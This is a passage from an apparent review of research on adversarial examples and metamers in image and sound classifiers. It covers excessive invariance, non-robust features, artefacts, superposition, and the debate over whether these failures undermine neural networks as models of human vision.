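Jacobsen and colleagues also argue that a lack of training data isn't the cause. They trained an invertible network to distinguish points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one inside the other. It classified every test point correctly, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing how the network classified it.

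Excessive invariance is almost a description of what a metamer reveals. It also explains why the problem gets worse with depth, since invariance accumulates from stage to stage. Training with cross-entropy on labels is a less convincing cause, because Feather and colleagues found unrecognisable metamers in networks that learned without labels, and in HMAX, whose design came from studies of the visual cortex. It is also unclear how much the new loss proposed by Jacobsen and colleagues would help with photographs, because they tested it on digits.

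Tramèr and colleagues showed that reducing a classifier's excessive invariance can conflict with reducing its vulnerability to adversarial examples. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people put an image in a different category. If a classifier resists only changes smaller than ε*, a larger change that doesn't alter the category for people may still fool it. But if it resists every change up to some size above ε*, it must miss at least one change that does alter the category for people.

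A perfect measure of distance would avoid this dilemma by always placing images of the same category closer together than images of different categories. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the images correctly. Euclidean distance falls well short of this standard. In one photograph, a change of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

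Researchers tested classifiers on altered digits that people had given a new label. When the alterations changed each pixel by up to 0.3, an undefended classifier agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a classifier adversarially trained with the same limit never did. When the limit was 0.4, the undefended classifier agreed 51% of the time and the adversarially trained one 16%. These percentages are rough because people had relabelled only 21 of the 100 digits altered with the 0.3 limit and 37 of the 100 altered with the 0.4 limit. But classifiers trained to resist larger changes also tended to agree with people less often.

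Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary MNIST test digits because the dataset contains misleading clues. For example, people don't identify an 8 by counting bright pixels, but the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and small changes to the pixels hardly change the count.

This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise. Tramèr and colleagues note that Engstrom and colleagues found a similar improvement in robust networks' internal activations, but say their own argument concerns only the final label. Adversarial training can therefore reduce unwanted invariance inside a network while increasing it in the network's decisions.

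### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are responding to real patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains useful after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, even if the feature is not robust or people cannot see it.

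Their main experiment trained networks on images with labels that look wrong to people:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a different class, such as "frog".
2. Change the photograph by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, until a standard network labels it "frog". To people, it still looks like the same dog.
3. Replace its label with "frog".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

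In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always moved to the next class on the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse". They repeated the experiment with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, allowing changes of up to 3.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
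| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the new network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. If it had learned what people can see in its training images, it would have labelled dogs "frog" and got almost every test photograph wrong. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the class they were meant to imitate.

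As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with a robust network, which should respond much less to faint patterns. A network trained on the next-class version of those images got only 5.8% of test photographs right. It put 65.5% in the next class on the list, as if it had learned from the visible objects.

The experiment doesn't prove that every adversarial example uses such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. His finding doesn't affect the next-class version, where visible features point to the wrong answer.

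A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each colour value by less than 0.01. The main experiment shows that changes this faint can be informative when added to a photograph, but it doesn't follow that a fooling image of pure noise, built up from a blank canvas, contains the same kind of information.

In a less well-known experiment in their paper's appendix, Ilyas and colleagues started from noise and altered it to match the activations that each training photograph produced just before a network's final layer, which is essentially how Feather and colleagues later made metamers. They then gave each image the correct label of its photograph and trained a new network on these images. Images made with a standard network didn't resemble the photographs, but the new network trained on them still classified 45.6% of real test photographs correctly, compared with 10%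 expected by chance. Images made with a robust network did resemble the photographs, and the new network trained on them classified 84.1% correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues found that a network can learn something about real photographs from images that look like noise. This is the best evidence that the patterns in late-stage metamers aren't meaningless. But their images were only 32 pixels wide, and they didn't test them on people or apply the strict matching checks that Feather and colleagues used.

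A new network can learn from such images, even though existing networks mostly fail to recognise one another's late-stage metamers, because training adjusts its weights to the patterns it is given. An existing network's weights are already fitted to other patterns. Real photographs may contain many faint patterns that predict the label, and each network may rely on a different selection of them.

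Nearly blank images hardly ever transfer between encoders, which weakens another part of the theory. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples work on several networks because the networks learn similar faint patterns. They trained five network designs on the next-class images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. By this reasoning, nearly blank images should transfer too. Either the encoders rely on different patterns, or the dots exploit something other than useful patterns.

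### Useful artefacts

In the debate so far, the patterns are either a mistake or real information about the object. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) proposes that they may instead be artefacts, which the processing itself produces but which can still help with prediction.

A lens flare is an artefact of this kind. It reveals the position and brightness of a light, but its shape depends on the camera, and no object in the scene had that shape. The Gibbs phenomenon is another example. It occurs when a sum of smooth waves is used to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from 0 to 1. Close to the jump, the sum overshoots 1 by about 9%. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't lower its peak. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is, even though it exaggerates the height of the signal.

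A pattern is not necessarily an artefact just because people don't see it. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor, so they can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. The contrasts are real, and a bird's choice of mate may depend on them.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, every green emerald fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", so we can't tell from the observations alone which pattern to rely on. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice patterns that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner replies that other patterns might be just as reliable, and that a network might find them, especially in subjects such as protein folding that our ancestors never had to deal with.

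To separate such discoveries from artefacts, Buckner suggests finding out which parts of a network's design produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether changing the pattern has the effects one would expect if it were real.

The cases in vision and hearing allow rough versions of all three tests. Aliasing is the clearest example of an artefact, since researchers know which step produces it, and changing that step makes metamers easier to recognise. Late-stage metamers fail on other networks, which also suggests artefacts, although different networks could rely on different real patterns. In the monkey experiments, image changes designed with a standard ResNet-50 altered neurons' firing much less reliably than those designed with a robust one. Many of the patterns the standard network uses therefore seem to have little effect on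 those neurons, but this doesn't show whether the patterns carry real information about the photographs.

This account's main weakness is that it doesn't predict which images will fool a network. It also makes what counts as an artefact depend on the purpose. Buckner points out that the lens flares in a *Star Trek* film aren't artefacts if the director wanted them there. Similarly, relying on a faint pattern to sort photographs may be welcome in a classifier but a defect in a model of human sight.

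### More features than units

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store features. A stage with 500 units can represent 500 features without overlap. If each image contains only a few features, the stage can represent many more than 500 by giving each feature its own combination of units, which is called superposition. These combinations overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

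Suppose two units represent five features, with directions spaced evenly around a circle. If one feature is fully active, with a strength of 1, the network also reads a strength of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. A threshold of 0.35 would filter out this error. But if both neighbours of the "dog" feature are fully active, the errors add up to 0.62, and the network detects a dog when none is present.

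In a large network, the overlaps can be much smaller. If 1,000 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.01, activating each of them at a strength of 0.1 produces a false "dog" signal of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. The calculation is the same as for the grey-speckle detector, with features in place of pixels. An ordinary photograph activates few of these features, and their errors partly cancel, but a search can activate all the features whose errors have the same sign.

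Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to fool. Adversarial training, which makes networks harder to fool, reduced superposition.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in one and observe the effect. Gorton and Lewis compared a standard ResNet-18 with three robust versions. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a stage's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately from the same number of features, as one would expect if those networks used less superposition.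 The activations may instead be simpler because adversarial training makes a network discard information, although Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition.

They also counted the active features at the last stage of the network they tested. The average was 126 for ordinary photographs and 351 for adversarial examples made with a multi-step search, but only 128 for examples made with a weaker, one-step attack.

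Gorton and Lewis studied only small changes. If superposition also explains fooling images, those images should activate unusually many features, which researchers could check with the same tools. Metamers are harder to explain this way, because at the matched stage a metamer has almost the same activations as the photograph and so can't have many extra features there. Any interference would have to happen at earlier stages, where metamers matched at a late stage are very unlike their originals.

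The two modified AlexNets of Feather and colleagues are a further difficulty for the superposition explanation. They resisted adversarial examples about equally well, but people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's. Even if superposition determines how easy a network is to fool, something else must affect how recognisable its metamers are. Aliasing is one such factor. The search used to generate metamers is another, since smoothing the images during the search makes them somewhat easier for people to recognise without changing the network.

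### What the failures mean for models of human vision

Researchers also disagree about what such failures imply about networks as models of people. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that these failures are serious evidence against the models. Dujmović, who ran the experiments with competing foils with Bowers and Malhotra, is a co-author.

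Bowers and colleagues mainly criticise the way researchers rank networks. A network can score well on a benchmark by predicting people's answers or brain responses to a large set of pictures, but it may do so with features that merely tend to accompany the ones people use. To find out which features matter, researchers have to change one thing at a time, as psychologists do in experiments. Bowers and colleagues find that networks do badly when tested this way, and conclude that benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether networks and people recognise objects by similar means.

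The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network counts against that network and helps researchers build a better one. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues complained that Bowers and colleagues had offered no alternative model, and proposed adding more comparisons with people to the shared benchmarks.

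The brain recordings described earlier support the criticism of benchmarks, because networks that tied on natural photographs or sounds gave very different results on synthetic ones.

These results also support the claim that networks can improve. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable and, in the experiments with controversial sounds, gave much better predictions of brain responses. If the whole approach inevitably produced unrecognisable metamers, such changes to training should have made little difference. The alternatives that can be tested in the same way haven't done better, as HMAX and the hand-built model of hearing also failed. A theory stated only in words can't be tested this way, because it doesn't predict how the visual system would respond to a particular patch of noise.

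The results of Reznik and colleagues partly support both sides. The researchers measured how well classifiers agreed with people on a scale that also takes confidence into account, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The 17 robust classifiers not used to make the images scored between 0.28 and 0.52, while predictions based on other people's answers scored 0.74. The classifiers clearly have something in common with people, but they still match people's answers far less closely than other people do.

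Reznik and colleagues don't expect further progress on the usual robustness benchmark to close this gap. They suggest classifiers that learn what images of each category look like, instead of only how to tell the categories apart. They cite Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), who turned text-to-image generators into classifiers and found that these relied on shape much as people do and made similar errors. Such classifiers would also address the lack of constraints far from the training photographs. But they may not be enough, since Hein and colleagues cite evidence that generative models can be highly confident about inputs unlike their training data.

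The reply that failures lead to better models is convincing only if new searches don't find similar failures in those models. Networks retrained on fooling images often handled those images well but accepted new ones just as readily. A new model of vision should therefore be tested on stimuli made specifically for it after its training is complete. It is still unclear how strict the standard should be, because nobody has been able to run such a search on an individual person, who may also have invariances that other people don't share.
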